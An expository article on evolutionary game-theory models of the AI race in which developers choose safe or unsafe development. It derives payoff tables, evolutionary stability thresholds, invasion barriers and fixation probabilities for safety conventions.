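# Whether a few unsafe developers can overturn a safety convention in evolutionary models of the AI race

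## The race game and how developers copy one another

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread through a population when each individual's gains depend on what others do. Biologists, most notably John Maynard Smith, developed it in the 1970s to study natural selection. Economists and social scientists later applied it to human groups, replacing inheritance with imitation, with people or firms copying those who are doing well. Since 2019, a small group of researchers has applied the theory to AI development, particularly to the worry that companies or states competing to build a powerful system first will skip safety work to save time. This competition is usually called an AI race.

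Suppose that all developers take safety precautions, although no authority makes them do it. Each one is careful while the others are careful too, so we can call this a safety convention. Then a few developers start to cut corners. If they prosper, others copy them and the convention unravels, but they may instead do worse than the careful majority and gradually return to taking precautions. To find out which happens, a modeller has to specify what each kind of developer earns and how earnings affect which developers get copied.

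### The race

Much of the evolutionary work on this question uses one game or a close variant of it. Four researchers at universities in Teesside, Lisbon and Brussels introduced the game in a preprint, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The 2020 journal version changed the subtitle from "the race for AI supremacy" to "an idealised AI race", which is a fair description of the game.

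Two developers compete to be the first to complete W development steps. In every round, each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE means following safety precautions, which lowers the developer's payoff by c that round, and moving forward one step. UNSAFE means ignoring the precautions, which avoids this loss, and moving forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer who always plays SAFE therefore finishes in W rounds, and one who always plays UNSAFE finishes in W/s. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, that is 100 rounds against about 67.

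In each round, the two developers split a market for intermediate AI products, worth b, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish the race wins a prize B, which is much larger than b. If they finish together, they share the prize.

These gains come with the risk of a setback, in which a developer loses its entire payoff, including the prize. The probability of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer played UNSAFE, and reaches p_r if it always did. In the basic version, a setback affects only the developer who took the risk.

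Han and colleagues also include a crude form of regulation. In each round, an unsafe developer is caught with probability p_fo. Customers then refuse its product, so it earns nothing from that round's market and a safe rival collects the whole of b. This matters in long races but has little effect compared with the prize in short ones, so Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) left it out of the game in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. The formulas below also omit it.

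In the 2020 incentives paper, the length of the race is random. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability, and W becomes the average number of rounds. The paper also points out that very little in the set-up is specific to AI. A drug company that skimps on clinical trials to reach the market first is playing much the same game, and so is a laboratory in a vaccine race.

Most of the published figures use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which give the following earnings for a single round.

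| Earnings per round | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays SAFE | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Developer plays UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Two safe developers split a market of 4 evenly, and each pays 1 for its precautions. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe developer, which is faster, takes 2.4. The safe developer gets 1.6 and still pays 1 for precautions. Two unsafe developers split the market evenly and pay nothing.

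In this table, UNSAFE earns more than SAFE whatever the rival does. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, 2 each against 1 each, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual defection leaves both sides worse off. The only reason for developers in this model to choose SAFE, individually or jointly, is the risk of a setback, p_r.

Later papers have reused the same four numbers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), human participants race in pairs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports what happens when language models play the game, including in races with more than two companies.

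### What a whole race is worth

Each developer in the model follows a strategy, which is a rule for choosing actions throughout the race. Always Safe (AS) plays SAFE in every round, and Always Unsafe (AU) plays UNSAFE in every round. Conditional strategies open with one of the two actions and then copy the rival's previous move. They change the results considerably in long races, but AS and AU are enough to set up the problem.

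The relevant payoff is the average per round over the race. The formulas for the two strategies are below, followed by their values for W = 100, B = 10,000 and a setback probability of 0.6.

| Average payoff per round | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is AS | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Developer is AU | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 60.96 | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + b/2) = 30.8 |

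When two AS developers meet, they tie and each gets half the prize. Over 100 rounds, that comes to 50 per round, and the market adds another 1 per round.

An AS developer facing an AU rival always loses the race and earns only the 0.6 per round from its share of the market. If the unsafe winner suffers a setback, nobody gets the prize, a modelling choice that is quite harsh on safe developers.

The AU developer in the same race wins the full prize in W/s rounds, so the prize is worth sB/W, or 150, per round. The market adds 2.4 per round. The developer keeps all of this only if no setback occurs, so the total is multiplied by 1 − p_r, which is 0.4 here.

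Two AU developers tie and split the prize, again over the shorter race. Each would earn 77 per round without setbacks, but the risk of setbacks lowers the expected payoff to 30.8.

Two unsafe developers share the same B as two safe developers. When payoffs are averaged per round, the unsafe pair comes out ahead on the prize, before setbacks, only because it reaches the prize in two thirds of the time. Averaging this way makes sense if a developer who finishes early can move on to another race of similar value. If it can't, the total payoff would be the better measure, and once the prize dominates, any setback probability above zero would leave an unsafe pair worse off than a safe pair.

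Fernández Domingos and Han count total payoffs over the whole race. In their experiment, a race lasts nine rounds on average whatever the players do, so speed determines who wins but not how soon the prize arrives. With a prize of 100, a safe pair can expect 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 each, and an unsafe pair 68(1 − p_r) each, where p_r is the risk that a player runs by choosing UNSAFE in every round. The safe pair does better once that risk passes about 13 per cent. The corresponding threshold in the original game is 33 per cent, as shown below, so a threshold from one version does not apply to the other even though their round payoffs are the same.

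### The short race in one number

Whether a race counts as short depends on how the prize compares with the earnings along the way. When B/W is much larger than b, as in the example, where B/W is 100 and b is 4, the prize far outweighs the other payoffs and speed matters most. Han and colleagues call this the early regime. In a long race, the prize matters little, and the outcome depends on the market earnings and the cost of safety.

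For the short race one can drop the market terms and keep only the prize. It also helps to measure payoffs in units of B/(2W), which is half the prize spread over the length of a safe race, or 50 in the example. The four entries then become very simple:

| Short race, in units of B/(2W) | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is AS | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is AU | 2q | q |

Here q = (1 − p_r)s is the risk-adjusted speed of unsafe development, where s is its speed and p_r is the chance of a setback. An unsafe developer that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but loses everything six times out of ten has q = 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. This is lower than the safe developer's speed of 1, which needs no adjustment because safe developers never suffer setbacks.

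The simplified payoffs are close to the full ones. Dividing the full payoffs by 50 gives 1.02 and 0.012 for the safe developer and about 1.22 and 0.62 for the unsafe one, compared with simplified entries of 1, 0, 1.2 and 0.6. Every entry is off by less than 0.03, so it is reasonable to work with q and return to the full payoffs when a result is close to a boundary. Putting detection back in also changes little. With the p_fo of 0.5 that the 2019 paper uses for its short-race figures, the payoff of an AU developer against an AS rival falls from 60.96 to 60.48.

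A first result now takes one line. In a population where everyone is safe, each developer earns 1. Where everyone is unsafe, each earns q. The all-safe population is better off when q is below 1, which is the same as

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development (s = 1.5), the threshold is 0.33. It rises to 0.5 at s = 2 and 0.67 at s = 3. For the standard example, the threshold calculated from the full payoffs, including market terms but not detection, is 0.338. Han and colleagues show that the short-race threshold is the same regardless of how many developers take part in one race.

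Below the threshold, where q exceeds 1, developers do better even as a group by cutting corners. The paper calls this region the innovation zone and argues that regulation there would do harm. That conclusion deserves some caution, because "better off" refers only to the developers' average payoff, and the model doesn't include the public. In the supplementary material, setbacks can also take away part or all of the safe rival's payoff, and the short-race conditions stay the same. This result offers little reassurance, because a safe developer who has lost the race to an unsafe one has only 0.6 left out of a possible 51, so losing that too can't shift the comparison much.

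This comparison covers only two uniform populations. Whether a population that starts out safe will remain so also depends on the other payoffs. Physicists and biologists who study cooperation classify games like this by the order of their payoffs. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) sets out a scheme that fits the short race well if SAFE is treated as cooperation. When q is between a half and 1, a developer's best outcome is being unsafe against a safe rival (2q), followed by mutual safety (1), mutual corner-cutting (q), and being safe against an unsafe rival (0). That order defines the prisoner's dilemma. When q is below a half, mutual safety becomes the best outcome, and the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. At s = 1.5, the game changes from one to the other at a setback probability of two thirds. Mutual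 safety beats mutual corner-cutting in both games, but a single developer among safe rivals gains from being unsafe only in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Copying

The second half of the model describes how developers use this information. Each developer has a strategy, occasionally compares itself with another developer, and may switch to the other's strategy. Developers do not look ahead or calculate the best response to their rivals.

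The population consists of Z developers, 100 in most of the published work, but only two compete in each race in the basic game. Every developer is equally likely to meet every other, and its success is its average payoff across its possible pairings. With five AU developers among 100, for example, each AS developer has 94 potential rivals like itself and five unsafe ones. In *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later account of the model, the population includes all development teams, which may be companies or nations.

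Biologists call the average payoff fitness, and these models keep the term. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) describes it as social success, which suits companies better. Fitness here stands for results that others can see and envy, such as revenue or a lead in the market. In this model, a successful strategy spreads because other developers copy it, not because companies reproduce or die.

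*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, a study of repeated games, describes one step of such a copying process. A randomly chosen member of the population reconsiders its strategy. With a small probability μ, it tries a random strategy. Otherwise, it picks another member at random as a role model, compares their payoffs, and decides whether to imitate that member.

The decision itself follows a formula that Traulsen and colleagues took from statistical physics, where it bears the name of Enrico Fermi. If developer A has fitness f_A and its role model B has fitness f_B, then A adopts B's strategy with probability

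1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

If a developer and its role model earn the same, the developer copies the role model with probability one half. This probability rises towards 1 as the role model's earnings increase relative to the developer's and falls towards 0 as they decrease, but it never reaches either, so a developer will sometimes copy a rival that is doing worse. One can interpret this as error or as companies having limited information about each other's results.

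The selection intensity β controls how strongly the difference in payoffs affects the decision. At β = 0, payoffs have no influence and each comparison is decided at random with equal odds. When β is large, the strategy with the higher payoff wins nearly every comparison. The rule depends only on payoffs, so modelling developers who copy a strategy simply because most others use it requires a different rule.

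The strength of selection that a value of β represents depends on the units of the payoffs it multiplies. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that multiplying all payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor, while adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect. Han and colleagues mostly use β = 0.1, which is stronger selection than it looks because payoffs in their short race run to 50 or 60. In the units of the simplified table, where mutual safety is worth 1, the same intensity is β = 5. The 2020 incentives paper mostly uses 0.01, or 0.5 in those units. The race papers average a player's payoffs over all its encounters, whereas Traulsen and colleagues add them up. In a population of 100 the sum is 99 times the average, so a given β represents far stronger selection in Traulsen and colleagues' version.

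The mutation rate, μ, determines how often developers try a strategy without copying it from another developer. Without mutation, the process would stop permanently once all developers shared one strategy, because they would have no other strategy to imitate, and a safety convention could never be challenged from within. In biology, a mutation is a copying error in a gene. For social and economic systems, *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) refers to learning errors and innovations, and many authors call μ the exploration rate. Among AI companies, mutation could represent new management dropping a testing programme to see what happens, or a start-up that never had one. The motive makes no difference in the model. Han and colleagues assume that μ is so small that a new strategy either dies out or takes over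 the whole population before the next one appears. This assumption mainly serves to simplify the calculations.

The race papers mostly print thresholds and plots, so the worked figures below come from putting the published parameter values into the published payoffs, with p_fo set to zero. In a population of 95 AS and five AU developers, with a setback probability of 0.6, an AS developer earns (94 × 51 + 5 × 0.6)/99, or about 48.5, and an AU developer earns (95 × 60.96 + 4 × 30.8)/99, or about 59.7. A safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches with probability 0.76 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the same gap in earnings gives a probability of 0.53, which is close to chance.

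Leaving mutation aside, a developer can change strategy only when its role model uses the other one. The chance that a given step pairs a safe developer who is reconsidering with an unsafe role model is 0.95 × 0.05, just under five per cent, and the opposite pairing is equally likely. So in about nine steps out of ten, the two developers already share a strategy and nothing can change. At β = 0.1, the number of unsafe developers rises by one with probability 0.036 per step and falls by one with probability 0.012. Corner-cutting spreads on average, since an increase is about three times as likely as a decrease, but a run of decreases can still eliminate five unsafe developers.

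If the setback probability rises to 0.8 with everything else unchanged, the five unsafe developers earn about 29.9 each, while those in the safe majority still earn 48.5. A safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one then switches with probability 0.13.

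## Evolutionary stability and the invasion barrier

With five unsafe developers among 100, corner-cutting tends to spread when the setback probability is 0.6 and to decline when it is 0.8. Somewhere between these values, the safety convention starts to resist a small minority. The standard way to find that point is to check whether SAFE is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), meaning one that, once universal, earns more than any sufficiently rare alternative.

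### What counts as stable

The idea of evolutionary stability comes from work on why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The accepted explanation was that restraint benefits the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory and computer simulation to show that it can also benefit the individual animal. To do so, they needed an exact account of when a behaviour would last under natural selection.

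Write E(I, J) for what a player earns by using strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, nearly every opponent uses I, so the payoffs against I normally decide the outcome. If I and J do equally well against I, the payoffs against J break the tie. Maynard Smith and Price added this tie-break because J could otherwise multiply by chance until J players met one another often. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, reduces the definition to the requirement that I earn more on average than J when J is rare.

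This is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by switching alone. *Evolutionary game theory* illustrates the difference with a game in which two players earn 2 each if both choose the first of two strategies and 1 each otherwise. Everyone choosing the second strategy is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still earns 1. But it isn't evolutionarily stable, because two switchers who meet earn 2 and others start to copy them. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have a Nash equilibrium and no ESS.

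An ESS also need not be good for the population that adopts it. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. The stable behaviour is to persist for a random length of time, and on average an animal then loses as much by displaying as it gains from the prize. The animals would all do better if contests were very short, but a mutant that persisted slightly longer would then do better still.

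### The test applied to the short race

Han and colleagues evaluate their race by risk dominance, which compares the two conventions and gives a different threshold from the ESS test. But their payoffs are enough to apply the ESS test, and the figures below follow from them.

In the simplified short race, a lone unsafe developer earns 2q, twice its risk-adjusted speed, while its safe rivals earn 1. SAFE is therefore an ESS when 2q is below 1, which is the same as

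p_r > 1 − 1/(2s).

The threshold is 0.667 at s = 1.5, 0.75 at s = 2 and 0.833 at s = 3. Exactly at the threshold, the two strategies earn the same against SAFE, and SAFE loses the tie-break because it earns nothing against an unsafe rival. With the full payoffs, including the market terms, the threshold in the standard example falls only from 0.667 to 0.665.

UNSAFE passes the test far more easily. In an all-unsafe population, each developer earns q, and one that switches to SAFE earns 0. UNSAFE is therefore an ESS whenever p_r is below 1. With the full payoffs the threshold is 0.992, because a safe developer that loses the race still earns a little from the market. Even if unsafe developers lose everything nine times out of ten, none gains by being the first to switch to SAFE.

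Much of this robustness comes from the rule that nobody collects the prize when an unsafe winner suffers a setback. If the safe runner-up received the prize, a lone safe developer would out-earn its unsafe rivals once p_r passed about 0.43. The condition for SAFE to be an ESS would not change, because it depends only on what each strategy earns against a safe rival.

In the standard example, the short race is a prisoner's dilemma when p_r is between 0.33 and 0.667. At p_r = 0.5, every developer prefers universal safety, worth 1, to universal corner-cutting, worth 0.75, yet a lone defector earns 1.5. UNSAFE earns more than SAFE in this range whatever the mix of developers, so defectors keep their advantage as others follow. *Evolutionary game theory* describes the same outcome for the prisoner's dilemma in a very large population, where any number of defectors, however small, eventually takes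 over. Agreement that universal safety is best protects the convention here only if it leads to a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cutting corners.

Above 0.667, SAFE and UNSAFE are both evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs). Maynard Smith pointed out that when a game has several ESSs, the population's initial composition determines which one it reaches. We therefore cannot tell from SAFE being an ESS how large an unsafe minority the convention can survive.

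### How large a minority the convention can absorb

Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, define the invasion barrier as the highest mutant share below which the original strategy always earns more than the mutant. *Evolutionary game theory* reports a 1979 theorem showing that, in two-player games, a strategy is an ESS exactly when some barrier above zero holds against every alternative.

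For the short race, the barrier takes a few lines to derive. Let ε be the share of unsafe developers in a very large population. A safe developer meets a safe rival with probability 1 − ε and earns 1, and otherwise earns nothing, so its average payoff is 1 − ε. An unsafe developer earns 2q against a safe rival and q against an unsafe one, which averages to 2q(1 − ε) + qε, or q(2 − ε). SAFE earns more when

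1 − ε > q(2 − ε),

and solving for ε gives the barrier:

ε < (1 − 2q)/(1 − q).

Equivalently, the share of safe developers must exceed q/(1 − q).

Both kinds of developer earn less as the unsafe share rises, but safe developers lose more. Each percentage point of unsafe rivals lowers a safe developer's payoff by 0.01 and an unsafe developer's by only q times as much. This is because a safe developer gets nothing from a race against an unsafe rival, while an unsafe one still has a chance at half the prize. Unsafe developers can therefore earn less than safe ones while they are a small minority but more once that minority is large enough.

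At s = 1.5, the barrier rises quickly with the setback probability:

| Setback probability (p_r) | A lone unsafe developer earns (2q) | Each developer earns if all are unsafe (q) | Invasion barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 82% |

The full payoffs put each barrier about one percentage point higher.

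SAFE is an ESS in all four rows. But at a setback probability of 0.70, the convention fails if a fifth of developers drop their precautions at about the same time, while at 0.90 it recovers even if four fifths do. *Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Games with Fuzzy Payoffs* (2015) also treats the barrier as a measure of how vulnerable a population is to invasion.

A higher barrier means a more stable population in the sense of *Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Games with Fuzzy Payoffs*, but it doesn't measure how strongly the payoffs favour SAFE when the unsafe share is below the barrier. At p_r = 0.70 with 15 per cent of developers unsafe, a safe developer earns 0.85 and an unsafe one 0.83. With 25 per cent unsafe, they earn 0.75 and 0.79. These gaps are small, so the unsafe minority shrinks slowly below the barrier and grows slowly above it.

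The steep rise also matters when applying the model, because moving the setback probability from 0.70 to 0.75 more than doubles the barrier, and nobody knows the real probability to within five percentage points. The barrier is also sensitive to speed. At p_r = 0.80, raising s from 1.5 to 2 lowers the barrier from 57 to 33 per cent, and at s = 2.5 no barrier remains. A new technique that made corner-cutting faster without making it riskier could therefore undermine a convention that had looked secure.

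The barrier reaches one half at a setback probability of 0.78. At that probability, the two conventions can withstand equally large minorities, and risk dominance switches from one convention to the other. All these figures assume that developers copy strategies based only on their payoffs, and the barrier changes if developers also copy strategies because they are common.

### More than two teams in a race

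So far each race has had two developers. In the supplementary material to their paper, Han and colleagues extend the game to N teams, where N counts the competitors in one race and not the whole population. If all N teams are safe, they finish together and each gets B/(NW) per round. If exactly one is unsafe, it finishes first and takes the whole prize, for an expected (1 − p_r)sB/W per round. SAFE is an ESS when the equal share is worth more, which requires q to be below 1/N, or

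p_r > 1 − 1/(Ns).

With two teams, this is the threshold already found. With five teams and s = 1.5, it rises to 0.867. Adding competitors shrinks each safe team's share of the prize but doesn't change a lone defector's winnings, so the temptation to defect grows with N. Universal safety is collectively better above 0.33 whatever N is, so the range in which one defector can undo it widens from 0.33–0.667 with two teams to 0.33–0.867 with five.

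The barrier falls as well. Let x be the share of safe developers in the population. A safe team gets part of the prize only if all its N − 1 rivals are safe, while an unsafe team splits the prize with whatever other unsafe teams are in the race. Averaging over all possible groups, SAFE earns more when

x^(N−1) > q(1 + x + x² + … + x^(N−1)).

For N = 2, this reduces to the earlier condition. The table gives the ESS threshold at s = 1.5 and the barrier at a setback probability of 0.90.

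| Teams in one race (N) | ESS threshold for p_r | Invasion barrier at p_r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.778 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.867 | 13% |
| 7 | 0.905 | none |

A safety convention that can survive the defection of four in five developers when they race in pairs can survive the defection of only about one in eight when they race in groups of five. With seven teams, even a single developer gains by being unsafe. The number of companies competing for the same prize therefore matters at least as much as the risk of a setback, and the two-team results are the most favourable to safety.

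Blanc and Hansen note that an ESS in a game with more than two players may lack a single invasion barrier that holds against every alternative, and they cite a four-player example. This problem does not arise when UNSAFE is the only alternative to SAFE.

### What the two tests assume

An ESS must resist every alternative, but the only alternative considered here is Always Unsafe. The rules of the race allow others. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, a developer that played UNSAFE in just two rounds would finish in 99 rounds, one ahead of an always-safe rival, and take the whole prize. Its risk of a setback would be only 2/99 of p_r, less than 2 per cent even at p_r = 0.90, and it would earn nearly twice as much as its safe rivals. SAFE is not an ESS against that strategy at any setback probability. Han and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies are possible and leave them out for simplicity.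 The thresholds above therefore apply only to a choice between full precautions and none.

Both tests also cover only one small intrusion at a time. If a second group of developers turns unsafe before the first has died out, their shares add up, and at p_r = 0.70 two groups of 10 per cent are enough to cross the barrier. Different kinds of mutant can also help each other. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju, 2012) shows that an ESS can fail to outperform two mutants that arrive together, even when both are rare. Its counterexample is a mixed strategy, in which players choose at random between two actions. SAFE avoids this weakness above its threshold, because every alternative on the list earns strictly less against SAFE than SAFE earns against itself.

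In the simulation in Maynard Smith and Price, a tie between two strategies can let a third take over. Retaliators fight by the conventional rules unless an opponent escalates. Mice never escalate, so among retaliators they do equally well and their numbers can drift upwards. A third type, the prober-retaliator, occasionally escalates to see whether its opponent will respond. It scores 26.9 when it meets retaliators, compared with 29.0 for a retaliator, but it scores 56.7 when it meets mice. Once mice make up more than 7 per cent of the population, prober-retaliators replace retaliators as the main type.

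Finally, the calculations assume a population so large that luck averages out, which Blanc and Hansen describe as infinite. In such a population, under the copying rule of the race models, the strategy with the higher payoff always spreads, and selection intensity affects only how fast. Real populations of AI developers are small, so the payoffs must be corrected because no developer races against itself, and chance can affect the outcome. In a population of 100 at p_r = 0.70, with 15 unsafe developers, only four more are needed to cross the barrier, and this can happen if safe developers copy unsafe rivals with lower payoffs by mistake.

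## Fixation probability in a finite population

With 15 unsafe developers among 100, a setback probability of 0.70 and β = 0.1, developers copy the unsafe strategy by mistake often enough that there is a 31 per cent chance that everyone ends up unsafe.

A strategy with an advantage can also die out by chance before anyone copies it. In a small population, the likelihood of a takeover is therefore usually measured by the fixation probability, ρ, the chance that a single developer's new strategy spreads to the whole population.

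### Deriving the formula

Let i be the number of unsafe developers in a population of Z, and suppose that no other strategies appear before i reaches 0 or Z. At each step, i rises by one with probability T⁺(i), falls by one with probability T⁻(i), or stays the same. This is a random walk that stops at 0 or Z. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the probability that such a walk ends at Z.

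Write φ(i) for the chance that all developers end up unsafe when i of them are unsafe now. At the ends, φ(0) = 0 and φ(Z) = 1. In between, the chance now must equal the average of the chances after the next step:

φ(i) = T⁻(i) φ(i − 1) + T⁺(i) φ(i + 1) + [1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)] φ(i).

Collecting terms gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i) [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)], where γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i).

The ratio γ(i) is above 1 when the unsafe group is more likely to lose a member than to gain one. According to the equation, going from i to i + 1 unsafe developers adds γ(i) times as much to the chance of a takeover as going from i − 1 to i did. The first unsafe developer adds φ(1), the second adds γ(1)φ(1), the third adds γ(1)γ(2)φ(1), and so on. Together, these Z increments take φ from 0 to 1, so they must sum to 1. Dividing by the sum gives the fixation probability:

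ρ = φ(1) = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(Z − 1)].

If k developers are unsafe at the start, the chance of a takeover is ρ times the sum of the first k terms in the square brackets.

The copying rule in the race papers makes γ easy to calculate. A safe developer is as likely to pick an unsafe role model as the reverse, so the pairing probabilities cancel. Only the difference in payoffs is left:

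γ(i) = e^(−β[f_U(i) − f_S(i)]),

where f_U and f_S are the average payoffs of unsafe and safe developers.

When β is 0, every γ equals 1, so the terms in the brackets are Z ones and ρ = 1/Z. Without selection, each of the Z developers is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everybody eventually shares. Selection favours a takeover if ρ is above this neutral benchmark and opposes one if ρ is below it. A favoured strategy can still fail most of the time. In a population of 100, for example, a strategy that fails 98 times out of 100 is favoured, because its ρ of 0.02 is above the benchmark of 0.01.

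### One corner-cutter among 100

At a setback probability of 0.70 with Z = 100, the full payoffs give

f_U(i) − f_S(i) = 0.281i − 5.05.

A lone unsafe developer earns 45.7 per round, while its safe rivals average 50.5. Unsafe developers earn less than safe ones when their number, i, is at most 18, and more when it reaches 19.

At β = 0.1, γ(1) is 1.61, so the lone unsafe developer has a 62 per cent chance of going back to SAFE before anyone copies it. Even if another developer does copy it, the unsafe group is more likely to shrink than grow until it reaches 19. The products of the γs rise to about 73 and then shrink. The terms sum to 1,099, so the chance that a lone unsafe developer takes over the population, ρ, is about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. This is an eleventh of the neutral rate.

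The chance that unsafe developers take over rises steeply with the size of their initial group. Five take over with probability 0.013, well below the 0.05 expected under neutral drift. Fifteen take over with probability 0.31, twice the neutral 0.15, even though they start below the barrier. In a population of this size, the barrier is the point above which the number of unsafe developers is more likely to rise than fall at the next change, and a safety convention can fail even when that number starts well below it.

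Weaker selection also changes the result for a lone unsafe developer. At β = 0.01, ρ is 0.017, so the developer is more likely to take over than the benchmark of 0.01, which applies when payoffs play no role, even though it initially earns less than everyone else. This happens because unsafe developers gain an advantage later in the walk. The payoff gap starts at 4.8 against them but reaches 22.7 in their favour when only one safe developer is left, and they are ahead in 81 of the 99 mixed populations. Under strong selection, few walks get past the first 18 steps, so the later advantage hardly matters, but under weaker selection enough get through by luck. The two effects balance at a β of about 0.032.

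### Resisting both invasion and takeover

A convention can thus pass the ESS test while selection favours its replacement. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues proposed a definition of stability that rules this out in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). Under their definition, a strategy is evolutionarily stable in a population of a given size if selection opposes both invasion and replacement. Selection opposes invasion if a single mutant earns less than the residents, and it opposes replacement if the mutant's fixation probability is below the neutral benchmark.

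They also worked out what the requirement on fixation means for the payoffs when selection is weak. Putting the simplified short-race payoffs into their conditions, SAFE is stable against UNSAFE if

2q < (Z − 2)/(Z − 1) and q < (2Z − 4)/(5Z − 4),

where q is the risk-adjusted speed, (1 − p_r)s. The left-hand condition concerns invasion and the right-hand one fixation. In this game the fixation condition is always the harder to meet. As Z grows, the invasion condition approaches the ordinary ESS requirement that q be below 0.5, while the fixation condition approaches q below 0.4.

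The limit of 0.4 is an instance of what Nowak and colleagues call the one-third law. Suppose that two strategies are each stable in an infinite population, with an unstable mixture between them. The share of mutants in that mixture is the invasion barrier. In a large population under weak selection, a single mutant is more likely than a neutral one to take over if the barrier is below one third.

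Traulsen and Hauert give the intuition behind the fraction. During an invasion, a mutant meets other mutants in a third of its interactions on average, and residents in the rest. Most invasions die out while mutants are rare, but the successful ones pass through every possible mixture of mutants and residents. The relevant payoffs are therefore those in a population that is one-third mutant. If a third of developers are unsafe, a safe developer earns 2/3 and an unsafe one earns q(2 − 1/3), or 5q/3. These payoffs are equal at q = 0.4.

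With s = 1.5, this corresponds to a setback probability of 0.733, above which an unsafe mutant is less likely than a neutral one to take over. The same calculation for a lone safe developer in an unsafe population gives 1/3 for SAFE and 4q/3 for UNSAFE. These are equal at q = 0.25, which corresponds to a setback probability of 0.833. A safe mutant is more likely than a neutral one to take over only above that probability.

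The picture differs from the infinite-population one at both ends. Between 0.667 and 0.733, SAFE is an ordinary ESS, but it fails the stricter definition because selection favours its replacement. From 0.733 to 0.833, both conventions are stable. Above 0.833, UNSAFE loses the stability that the ordinary test gives it, even though the first developer to adopt SAFE still earns nothing in the simplified game. (Which convention prevails in the long run depends on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities, a separate comparison from either one's distance to the benchmark.)

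These thresholds hold only if selection is very weak. Nowak and colleagues derived the law for the Moran process, a model in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness. Traulsen and Hauert show that it also holds for the copying rule in the race papers. They also show that the law requires the selection intensity β multiplied by the population size to be much smaller than 1. For 100 developers and the usual β of 0.1, that product is 500 in the units of the simplified table, and it is still 50 when β is 0.01.

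The published race results therefore fall far outside the range where the law applies exactly. With the full payoffs and 100 developers, selection opposes the takeover of an unsafe mutant when the setback probability is above 0.734 in the weak-selection limit, above 0.714 at β = 0.01, and above 0.689 at β = 0.1. As selection gets stronger, this threshold approaches the one for invasion. For the parameters that Han and colleagues mostly use, the stricter definition therefore raises the threshold for SAFE by only about two percentage points.

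### When there are only a few developers

Population size matters much more when Z is small. A lone unsafe developer is at a disadvantage only if 2q is below (Z − 2)/(Z − 1), which is 0.99 for 100 developers, 0.75 for five and 0.5 for three. The thresholds below are for s = 1.5 and use the simplified payoffs. The last two columns show the chance of a takeover at a setback probability of 0.70, calculated from the full payoffs at β = 0.1, and the neutral benchmark.

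| Developers (Z) | A lone unsafe developer earns less than its rivals above p_r = | Selection opposes its takeover above p_r = (weak selection) | Chance of takeover at p_r = 0.70 | Neutral benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.879 | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 62% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.768 | 31% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.684 | 0.750 | 12% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.670 | 0.737 | 0.09% | 1% |

At a setback probability of 0.70, a single defector almost never overturns a safety convention among 100 developers, but usually does among five.

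This happens because the defector never races against itself, while all its rivals race against it. With five developers and a setback probability of 0.70, each developer earns 1 in the simplified game as long as all are safe. If one turns unsafe, it earns 2q, or 0.90, because its four rivals are all safe. Each safe developer now loses one of its four possible races and averages 0.75, so the defector earns less than before but more than its rivals. In a population of 100, the same defection would lower the safe developers' average only to 0.99, and the defector would earn less than they do.

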